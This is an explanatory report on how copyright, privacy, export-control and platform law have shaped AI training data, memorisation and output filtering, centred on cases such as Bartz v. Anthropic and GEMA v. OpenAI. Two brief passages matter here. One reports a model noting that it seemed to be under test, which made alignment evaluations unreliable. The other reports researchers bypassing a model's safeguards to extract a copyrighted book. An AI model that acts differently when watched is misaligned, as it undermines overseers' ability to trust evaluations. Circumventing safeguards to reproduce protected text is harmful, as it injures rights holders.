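# How laws not written for safety have steered the technical path of AI

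## How can a law that says nothing about AI safety change how AI is built?

Copyright law protects authors, privacy law protects individuals, export controls serve national security, and the rules of websites and platforms protect the businesses that run them. None of these was written to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, but each affects a developer's access to text, personal data, chips, or customers. A developer who loses access to one of these has to pay more, build differently, or give something up. Incidental legal pressure is the effect on AI design of a law or rule made for a purpose other than AI safety.

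### How developers make a model

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. They can also remove material that raises copyright or privacy problems. They then pretrain the model. In this first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

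Later training needs less computing and more human labour. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. Some examples are synthetic data, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. Developers then connect the model to a chat interface, filters and other software, and release it. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. After release, developers monitor and update their models.

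*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) traces copyright law through each stage of building and using generative AI, which it calls the "generative-AI supply chain", to find where companies and users make choices with legal consequences. The same method works for the other laws in this report.

| Stage | Rules that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | Copyright, when developers copy works; privacy law, when the data describes people; platform rules on crawling and reuse |
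| Pretraining | Export controls on chips; copyright and privacy law, if the model memorises what it reads |
| Later training | AI companies' terms on using their models' outputs; privacy law, when developers train on users' conversations |
| Building the product and releasing it | Copyright and privacy liability for outputs; the rules of app stores and messaging services |
| Monitoring and updating | Privacy duties to correct or erase; export controls again, since running a model also takes chips |

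### What the rules were meant to do

The main purpose of copyright, according to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) in *Copyright Basics*, is to foster the creation and spread of works for the public's benefit. It gives authors exclusive rights over certain uses of their works, and so an economic reason to create them. AI training comes under copyright law because developers copy works to train on them. Discarding the copies afterwards does not change the infringement analysis, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, which the law firm Cline Williams summarised in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

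Privacy law gives people some say over what others do with information about them. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and people can ask it to show, correct or erase the data it holds about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) traces the GDPR back through a 1995 European directive to the OECD's privacy guidelines, which were written long before anyone trained a chatbot.

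Export controls let a government keep strategic goods from foreign militaries and other rivals. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls concern AI, but they are meant to limit a rival's access to computing power and do not address how the resulting models behave.

Platform rules are the conditions that websites, app stores, messaging services and AI companies set for using their data, services or outputs. They are private rules rather than legislation, and they protect revenue, servers and users. A company can enforce them by blocking access, suing for breach of contract, or invoking computer-misuse law such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute from 1986. The rules' legal force therefore depends largely on whether a court will treat a breach of the company's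 terms as a breach of the law.

### From a rule to a design

Legal pressure can reach a model's design by five routes:

- The developer loses an input: after authors sue, a company drops a collection of pirated books from its training data.
- An input costs more: a news archive that crawlers once copied for nothing now comes only with a paid licence.
- An output creates liability: a chatbot recites song lyrics word for word, and its developer adds a filter to stop it.
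- The developer must delete or trace data: a person asks for erasure, and engineers have to find out where that person's data went and whether the weights retain it.
- A route to users closes: a messaging service bars general-purpose chatbots, and the developer has to build an app of its own.

Some of these legal pressures change an AI system more deeply than others. A company that fears liability for outputs can put a filter in front of the model and leave the weights unchanged, whereas losing a large body of training text changes what the model learns. A duty to trace data affects the records a developer keeps before training begins. A developer may also respond to any of these pressures without changing the design, by paying, moving the work to another country, withdrawing the product, or risking a lawsuit.

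### Scarcity as a spur to invention

Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the idea that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to do without it. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of inputs "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Historians have used the idea to explain why American manufacturers, who were short of workers, mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. The closest equivalent for law is the Porter hypothesis, which holds that strict environmental regulation makes firms innovate faster.

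A law that makes an input more expensive may not redirect invention. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. A high price draws inventors towards a scarce input, but a large market draws them towards an abundant one, because more buyers will want tools that use it. The strength of each force depends on how easily users can replace one input with the other. If a law makes data expensive for only a few firms, toolmakers may keep building for the rest, which still have plenty of data.

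Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2009) gives an exact condition for scarcity of labour to encourage technological progress. If better technology lowers the amount that one more worker would add to output, it is "strongly labor saving", and scarcity encourages progress. If better technology raises that amount, scarcity discourages progress. Most standard models of economic growth fall into the second case. Acemoglu also notes that in a competitive market a wage floor above the going rate works like a cut in the supply of labour, so making an input more expensive can push technology in the same direction as making it unavailable.

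The same argument applies to training data as to labour. Better methods for producing synthetic text make an extra page of human writing less valuable, so developers have more reason to improve those methods when human writing is expensive. Expensive data also discourages them from pursuing designs that make each extra page more valuable. We cannot tell from theory alone whether a chip shortage leads to more efficient designs. A more efficient training method gets more out of each chip, but this may raise or lower the value of an additional chip, depending on how steeply the returns to computing fall off.

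In a hypothetical case, a developer needs 100 units of useful text to train a model. Human-written text costs $1 million a unit to collect and clean. Synthetic text costs $1.5 million a unit to generate and check, but each unit teaches the model only three quarters as much, so a useful unit costs $2 million. There is also a one-time cost of $60 million to set up the system that generates it. The developer uses human text until a court requires licences, which raise its cost to $3 million a unit. The 100 units would then cost $300 million, compared with $260 million for synthetic text including setup, so the developer switches. Some years later a higher court reverses the ruling, and human text returns to $1 million a unit. By then practice has cut the cost of synthetic text to $0.8 million per useful unit, so the developer keeps using it.

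| | Human text | Synthetic text | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | $100m | $200m + $60m set-up | Human |
| After the ruling | $300m | $200m + $60m set-up | Synthetic |
| After the reversal | $100m | $80m | Synthetic |

The ruling's effect depends heavily on the price of a licence. At $2.4 million a unit, human text would have cost $240 million, less than the $260 million for the substitute. The developer would have paid for the human text, and the ruling would have changed its costs but not the model.

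### Why an effect can outlast its cause

In the last row of the table, the ruling is gone but the developer still uses synthetic text. Economists call this path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one whose outcome can be strongly influenced by events long past, including accidents. His example was the standard keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged so that the typebars of an early typewriter would jam less often. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY, and it was cheaper for manufacturers to change their keyboards than for typists to retrain. David traced the lock-in to three conditions: parts that have to fit one another, costs that fall as more people use the same system, and investments that are hard to reverse.

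Arthur (1989) modeled the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* reproduces one version with numbers. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technique B starts at only 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions each, both would be worth 13, and after ninety each, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But every newcomer finds A ahead and picks it, so B is never adopted. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo such an outcome.

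Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that people can see ahead, so the owner of B could sell below cost at first and earn the money back later. They also attacked the evidence about keyboards, citing studies in which QWERTY's best-known rival was at most two to six percent more efficient. Puffert answers that in the disputed cases nobody knew the later payoffs when the choice was made. The critics' argument probably applies better to AI developers than to typists, because AI developers are few and rich and train new models often. A method that survives only because of a repealed law should not last long inside one company. Lock-in is more plausible for things that many developers share and none controls, such as public datasets or the customary terms of a data licence.

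### Telling whether the law did it

A change that follows a law may have other causes. In the example, suppose the price of synthetic text had fallen to $0.4 million per useful unit for purely technical reasons. A new developer would then have paid $100 million in total, $40 million for the text and $60 million for set-up, which is what human text cost at its old price. Any further fall would have made synthetic text cheaper even without a ruling. In that case, the law would have brought the change forward by some years rather than caused it.

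Timing is the simplest test of whether a rule led developers to adopt a method. If they adopted it before they could have foreseen the rule, the rule did not prompt it. Later adoption is only weak evidence that the rule did, since a lot happens in AI after any given date.

The reasons developers give in technical papers, court filings and public statements are more direct evidence, but patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it that way. A company involved in a lawsuit has a further reason not to explain why it removed a dataset, and one lobbying against a rule has reason to exaggerate the rule's cost.

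Comparing the firms a new rule covers with similar firms it doesn't cover gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Suppose the covered firms raise the synthetic share of their data from 10 to 40 percent, while the others go from 10 to 30 percent. The rule then accounts for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. Economists have used similar comparisons to study patents after the GDPR. The method works only if the two groups would have changed alike without the rule, and it understates the effect if the other firms copied what the covered firms invented.

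Often there are too few firms for that kind of comparison, but researchers can still check whether developers the rule did not apply to made the same change. If those developers made it first, lower cost or better performance is probably enough to explain it. This check matters for the efficient designs of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its competitors abroad could buy the chips that it could not.

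### What would make a model easier to align

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. No one can yet measure this directly with much confidence, so it is more practical to ask whether a legal pressure makes alignment work easier or harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts most technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control after deployment. These areas provide three yardsticks for judging the effect of a legal pressure.

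Control over what a model learns is part of AI development. It includes the developer's ability to choose the training data, know what it contains and leave things out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, careful filtering of training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release.

Risk assessment includes the ability to inspect and test a model, which depends on access, records, and whether test results can be trusted. Trusting the results has become a problem. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

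Control over a model includes the ability to correct or recall it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can recall published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot revise their training-time decisions after such a release, and that modified versions are hard to trace once they spread.

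A single change can be good by one measure and bad by another. If legal pressure leads a company to publish its model's weights, for example, outside researchers can examine the model far more closely than they could through a chat window, but the company can no longer withdraw it.

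## How has copyright law changed what models are trained on?

Early developers of language models gathered books and web pages wherever they could copy them. Since 2023, lawsuits have pushed some developers to buy books, license archives or use only text whose owners allow reuse. So far, though, US judges have objected more to how developers got their copies than to training itself.

### The Pile and Books3

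At the end of 2020, the volunteer research group EleutherAI published The Pile, a free collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. It let people outside the large companies train language models on documented data. About an eighth of it was Books3, a set of roughly 197,000 books that independent developer Shawn Presser had assembled from Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for pirated books. Presser wanted small developers to have the kind of data that OpenAI already had.

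Large companies used Books3 too. Anthropic downloaded it in early 2021, and Meta named it among the training data for its first Llama model in February 2023. That August, the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site that hosted Books3 to remove it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites takedowns of The Pile as an example of how unlicensed text keeps developers from sharing their datasets.

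Removing the file from a website did not affect the copies that companies already held. Newcomers and outside researchers, who had used The Pile to study how a model's behaviour depends on its training text, lost the most.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

US developers defend training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" purpose, one different from the original's, favours the copier. In a keynote printed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson summarised the developers' theory that authors write books to express ideas, while developers analyse them only as data.

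In June 2025 Judge William Alsup largely accepted this theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors. He held that copying books to train a model was fair use. Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company destroyed the paper copies and did not pass the scans to anyone else. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

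Anthropic began buying books, according to Alsup's opinion, because its staff had grown wary of training on pirated ones "for legal reasons". In February 2024 the company hired a former head of partnerships from Google's book-scanning project, who briefly approached publishers about licences and then let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. This began before authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, but after others had sued OpenAI and Meta. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to have changed the company's practice before any judge ruled.

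Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). At the usual legal minimum of $750 a work, damages would have totalled about $362 million. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason not to risk a trial. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

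In the settlement, authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims about the models' outputs and about conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards. The settlement did not grant Anthropic a licence. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

### Two rulings about market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over the Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for, and found both to be fair use on the evidence before him.

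Chhabria stressed that his ruling settled little. He wrote that Meta won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" (quoted in Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025, *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*). He thought market dilution was the better argument. A model trained on romance novels can produce vast numbers of new ones, which may cut sales of the originals even if it never copies a sentence. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors. If other courts side with Chhabria, buying a copy of each book will not be enough to protect developers, because the harm comes from what the model can produce.

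The third case concerned a much simpler system, a search engine built by ROSS Intelligence that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. To train it, ROSS paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages rated from great to irrelevant. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. The district judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

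On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. ROSS lost even though its search engine never showed a headnote to users.

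*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, presents the decision as a warning to companies like OpenAI. That probably goes too far, because the court noted that ROSS's system created no new text, and most chatbot developers do not train on a direct competitor's product to replace it. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), by contrast, criticizes the ruling as a disservice to fair use.

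The district court's reasoning in *ROSS* may matter more to chatbot developers than the result. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools. Samuelson called this kind of argument circular, because any owner could claim to have lost the fee the copier did not pay. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees. If higher courts count them, each new licensing deal will be further evidence that the market exists, which will strengthen the case against developers who train without a licence.

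| Source of text | Position after the rulings | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate libraries | Unfair in *Bartz*; fair in *Kadrey* on a thin record | Damages for every work |
| Print books, bought and scanned | Fair in *Bartz* | A later court accepts market dilution |
| A competitor's material | Unfair in *ROSS* when used to build a substitute | Other courts extend *ROSS* to chatbots |
| The open web | Not at issue in these three cases | Pending suits |
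| Licensed text | The owner has agreed | Cost, and limits in the contract |
| Openly licensed text | The owner has agreed in advance | False licence labels |

### What is still pending

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that US courts had not settled how copyright law applies to AI training by November 5, 2026. The number of lawsuits has grown quickly, from 59 in November 2025, by Samuelson's count, to 138 by late August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026).

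The case to watch is the combined suit by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* expected arguments on fair use there in August 2026, but the case was still pending in November. *Kadrey* also continues, with a trial due on issues other than training, according to a July summary by the law professor Contreras (2026). *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes judges as moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. They still disagree sharply about much else.

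EU law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, but *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that lawyers still dispute whether this covers AI training. Japan's copyright act allows commercial training and gives owners no opt-out. A restriction in one country may therefore affect where developers train a model more than what they train it on.

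### Who can afford a licence

A licence removes most of the legal risk, and it can supply text that crawlers can't reach. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. That May, the academic publisher Informa announced an initial fee of more than $10 million from Microsoft. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to an AI company, and would receive the same amount itself.

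The HarperCollins price allows a rough comparison for the books in the Anthropic settlement. The table assumes it costs $30 to buy and scan each book.

| Route | Cost per book | Cost for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and scan | $30 (assumed) | $14 million |
| Pirate, then settle | About $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| License for three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |

A bulk licence would probably cost less per title, and the developer wouldn't have to scan the books. But if *Bartz* is right, a company that wants books for training has little financial reason to license them. Licensing makes more sense for material that shops don't sell, such as a news agency's live feed or a forum's full archive.

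Licences can be hard to get for reasons other than price. According to Chhabria's ruling, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. After the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta used pirated copies. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS's request for a licence because ROSS was a competitor.

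Small developers are worse placed. A start-up that can buy second-hand books could not easily survive a lawsuit over them. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote the text in a pretraining dataset would cost billions of dollars. Cooper and colleagues add that exclusive deals keep new material from other developers, and that legal uncertainty favours companies with large legal teams.

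### The Common Pile

Developers without money for licences or lawyers can use text whose owners have already given everyone permission. Kandpal and colleagues investigated whether such text is enough to train a good language model. They counted a work as openly licensed if its owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They accepted Creative Commons licences that require only credit, and those that also require adaptations to carry the same licence, but excluded licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also included public domain works, such as US books published before 1929 and documents by federal employees.

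Licence labels are often wrong. In "license laundering", someone reposts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. The team dropped sources where it doubted that the label came from the copyright holder, including an existing collection of YouTube transcripts. It then chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. It also avoided text generated by language models, because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

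The result was the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. It contains code, patents, research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, encyclopedias, old books and technical forums. Few web pages carry an open licence, so the team searched 52 snapshots of the web for licence notices and checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

To compare the text itself rather than training methods, the team trained small models that differed only in their dataset. Each had 1.7 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) and was trained on 28 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and the model trained on the original Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, scored highest on most tests, though the Common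 Pile model did better on academic knowledge.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat similar models trained with the same amount of compute, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on code and academic questions but lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The Common Pile contains few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports, which matter especially for HellaSwag. The second Comma model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained on as much text.

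The first Llama was trained on Books3, so Comma's results suggest that a model of that size can do well without pirated books. But Comma also benefited from two more years of progress in filtering and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving those books out. The experiment with smaller models is better evidence, and in that experiment the best unlicensed collection still gave better results.

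A larger problem is the supply of text. The team trained the second Comma on about two passes through the first one's training mixture, so it was trained on some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size that beat Comma on most tests, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Reaching that figure with Comma's mixture would require repeating some sources more than 200 times, and the benefit of repetition fades long before that.

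When Kandpal and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no other model trained on openly licensed text that had as many parameters and as much training text as theirs. It is unclear whether anyone trained a larger one in 2026. Switzerland's Apertus has up to 70 billion parameters, but its developers excluded sites that had opted out rather than requiring open licences.

### Did the data change, or only how developers get it?

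A sceptic could say that copyright law has changed how companies obtain training text more than which texts they use. Anthropic replaced pirated books with bought ones, and a model learns much the same from either copy of a novel. Cooper and colleagues observe that leading developers had mined much of the high-quality text online before the legal position became clear. Neither the *Bartz* settlement nor the *Kadrey* ruling made a company remove anything from a trained model.

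Copyright law has probably not much changed which books the largest American developers train on, though companies publish too little about their training data for anyone to be sure. Judge Alsup's ruling gave these developers a cheap and lawful way to keep using in-copyright books, which is to buy print copies, so they have less reason to find out how well they could do without such books. The selection must have changed slightly, since a company that buys print books will miss works that exist only as e-books.

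Copyright law has more clearly changed what models are trained on when developers publish their data. These developers cannot share scanned books even if they may lawfully train on them, so they have had to choose different text. The Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed and public domain text, has many patents and few blogs because of what owners chose to license, and this mix affects the test scores of the Comma models trained on it.

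Music is another exception. The major record companies sued the song generator Suno in 2024. When Warner Music Group settled in November 2025, it announced that Suno would launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. A few companies control most commercial recordings, so Suno could license much of what it needed from them. Book rights, by contrast, are spread over hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers, and a chatbot developer can buy a copy of a book without asking any of them.

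## How has copyright law changed the design and outputs of models?

A developer that buys every book it trains on can still face a copyright claim if the finished model can repeat those books. A model memorises training text when it stores the text well enough to reproduce it closely or word for word. If the model gives a user a memorised passage, that output may be an infringing copy. The weights may also count as a copy of any text the model has memorised, in which case a company could infringe just by hosting or publishing the model.

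### How much book text models can reproduce

Models can reproduce a great deal of a few famous books but very little of most others. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) counted a 50-token passage as memorised if a model would reproduce it word for word at least half the time. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4 percent for the largest model in the first Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

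That difference helps explain why memorisation played little part in Kadrey's case. A bestselling, much-quoted writer would have had better evidence of it, but Judge Chhabria noted that nobody had got Llama to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

Commercial models have memorised books too. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four systems from 2025 on the first Harry Potter book. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77 percent of it nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96 percent, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent. These figures depend on both how much of the book a model has stored and how well its developer guards against extraction, so GPT-4.1's low score doesn't prove that its weights hold less of the book.

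### Does a model contain copies?

Two European courts issued opposing copyright rulings within two weeks. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit over the lyrics of nine songs, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the court found it unlawful both to store the lyrics in a model's parameters and to reproduce them in its output. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

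The Munich court inferred from ChatGPT's behaviour that the model had stored the song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model often gave each successive token of the memorised lyrics a probability close to 100 percent. OpenAI relied on the EU's text-mining exception, but the court replied that a lasting copy inside a finished model does not serve the mining. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

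A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photo agency's suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures.

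The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. Getty apparently could not show nearly identical outputs, according to the law firm Grünecker in *AI and Copyright Law*. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, on the IPKat blog, adds that the English ruling depends on complex findings of fact and on concessions by Getty. Image models can memorise training images, but they seem to do so rarely. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered only about a hundred near-copies when they tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data.

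Getty won permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

The Munich court repeated its view at the end of July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the song generator Suno and ordered the company to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still counts as a copy (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). They also applied US fair use law to Suno's training in the United States, and found that Suno had obtained the songs unlawfully by getting round YouTube's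 download restrictions.

The EU's highest court has yet to rule on whether a model contains copies. Its first case on generative AI involves a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But he said a chatbot that fetches news articles and reuses them in its answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

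Engineers' work depends heavily on which view of the weights prevails. The English ruling lets a developer whose model stores no works concentrate on the model's outputs, while the Munich rulings would also require developers to change or license what the weights retain. The Munich judges accepted that developers cannot easily remove text from a trained model, but still held them responsible. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require output filters together with licences or retraining.

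### Training a model to remember less

The oldest remedy is to remove duplicates from the training data. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. Copyright law had little to do with this remedy, since developers remove duplicates mainly to save computing and improve the model, and the 2022 study was about privacy. Removing duplicates also works poorly for the books most at risk of being reproduced, because thousands of web pages can quote a famous novel without being duplicates of one another.

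Goldfish loss changes the training itself. Training normally adjusts the weights to make every correct token more likely. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues left about one token in four out of the error calculation. The model still reads the omitted tokens but never learns to predict them in that passage. A formula selects the tokens to omit based on the preceding words, so a passage that appears many times has the same gaps each time.

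When the model recites the passage, it has to guess at every gap. If it guesses right 80 percent of the time, its chance of filling all of the roughly 50 gaps in a 200-token passage is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 70,000. In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss.

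With goldfish loss, a model learns less from each page. The method is also better at preventing exact copying than close imitation, which copyright law covers too. The Swiss developers of Apertus still used a version of it to pretrain their models.

### Blocking copies at the output

Filtering a model's output is cheaper than retraining the model, because a company can add a filter to a finished model. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has had an optional filter since 2022. It compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if they match. In 2023 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised to cover business customers' costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, provided they kept such filters on.

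A copyright lawsuit led to a legal obligation for Anthropic to keep filtering Claude's outputs, without any decision on whether training was lawful. Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against this and apply them to new models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate.

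Filters that look for exact matches miss copies with small changes. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a filter that blocked every word-for-word match but let through slightly altered copies. In code, a model may keep a program's structure and rename its variables. Looser matching catches more of these copies but becomes slow across billions of files.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) propose a faster search in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. Their system turns a piece of generated code into a list of numbers and retrieves the 100 files whose numbers are closest. It then compares short fingerprints of the code with only those 100 files. In a test collection of 100,000 snippets, it was up to 5.4 percent better than fingerprints alone at finding the source of fragments of 60 tokens or more with some names changed. The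 system traces code to its likely author and licence but does not block it, and it needs access to the training data.

### Near access-freeness

None of these methods defines how much resemblance is too much. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a formal standard in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They began from the principle that someone who never had access to a work cannot have copied it. For each protected work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without C. In the strictest version of the standard, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y:

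p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The number k, measured in bits, limits how much training on the work can raise the probability of any output. Suppose a safe model has a 1 in 2^300 chance of writing a certain paragraph by coincidence. If k is 20, the real model's chance is at most 1 in 2^280, so in practice it will never write that paragraph. The real model can still produce a stock phrase that the safe model writes often.

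Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data so that no protected work is in both halves, and trains one model on each half. For every possible output, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. Suppose the first model has memorised a passage and gives it a probability of 0.4, while the second gives it one in a million. If the two models agree on the relative likelihood of all other outputs, the lower values add up to about 0.6. After scaling, the passage has a probability of about 1.7 in a million, and k is about 0.7 bits.

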